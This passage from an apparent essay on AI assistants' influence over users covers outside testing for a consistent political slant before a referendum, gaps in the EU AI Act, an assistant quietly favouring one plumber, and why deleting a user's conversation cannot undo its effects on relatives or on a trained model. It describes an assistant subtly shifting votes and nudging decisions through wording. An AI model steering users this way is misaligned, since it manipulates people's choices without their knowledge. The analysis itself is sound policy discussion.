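The best remedy is to measure the assistant's total effect as well as asking individuals whether they approve of its influence. Before a referendum, outside testers could ask the assistant thousands of ordinary questions about it and publish any consistent slant, so that the developer could correct it in time. The testers would have to agree on what a balanced answer looks like, which is hard when one side has better arguments. The EU AI Act offers only limited help. Article 5 covers distorting the behaviour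 of a group, but shifting the vote by half a percentage point through slightly kinder wording would hardly count as impairing anybody's ability to decide. The Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to influence votes, but a general assistant isn't intended for that.

These effects also occur outside politics. If an assistant slightly prefers one of two equally good plumbers in a small town, every customer gets a working tap and has no reason to complain, but the other plumber may go out of business.

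### Deleting a conversation

Dana's psychologist can remove one puzzle time and recalculate the average in seconds. Omar can delete the conversation from his account, but he may go on believing that the operation is too dangerous. He would also lose the transcript, which is the best evidence of how the assistant influenced him, so he should look at it or save a copy first.

The conversation may also have affected other people. Perhaps Omar sent the list of risks to his sister, who has the same back problem, and she then put off seeing a surgeon. She never used the assistant, and deleting Omar's account would change nothing for her.

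If the developer has already trained a model on the conversation, deleting the text doesn't undo the training. Training on Omar's words slightly adjusted numbers in the model that millions of other conversations also adjusted, so there is no separate piece to take out. The surest way to remove the effect of his words is to retrain the model without them, which is far too expensive to do for each request. The developer would more likely leave his conversation out of the next model's training data.

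One conversation usually makes very little difference to a model, so Omar may not care whether his is removed. He may care more about what the developer learned from the test. If the developer found that listing the risks first brings people back, and made this the standard order for everyone, removing his data would not reverse that decision. Under Article 60, participants in the tests it covers can have their personal data deleted, but their withdrawal likewise does not affect what the company has already done.

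The developer could keep conversations from a test out of training until it has explained the test to the people in it and given them a month to refuse. It would have to keep each conversation linked to an account for that month. Omar could then refuse in time to keep his words out of the model, but he would still have lost his place on the waiting list.
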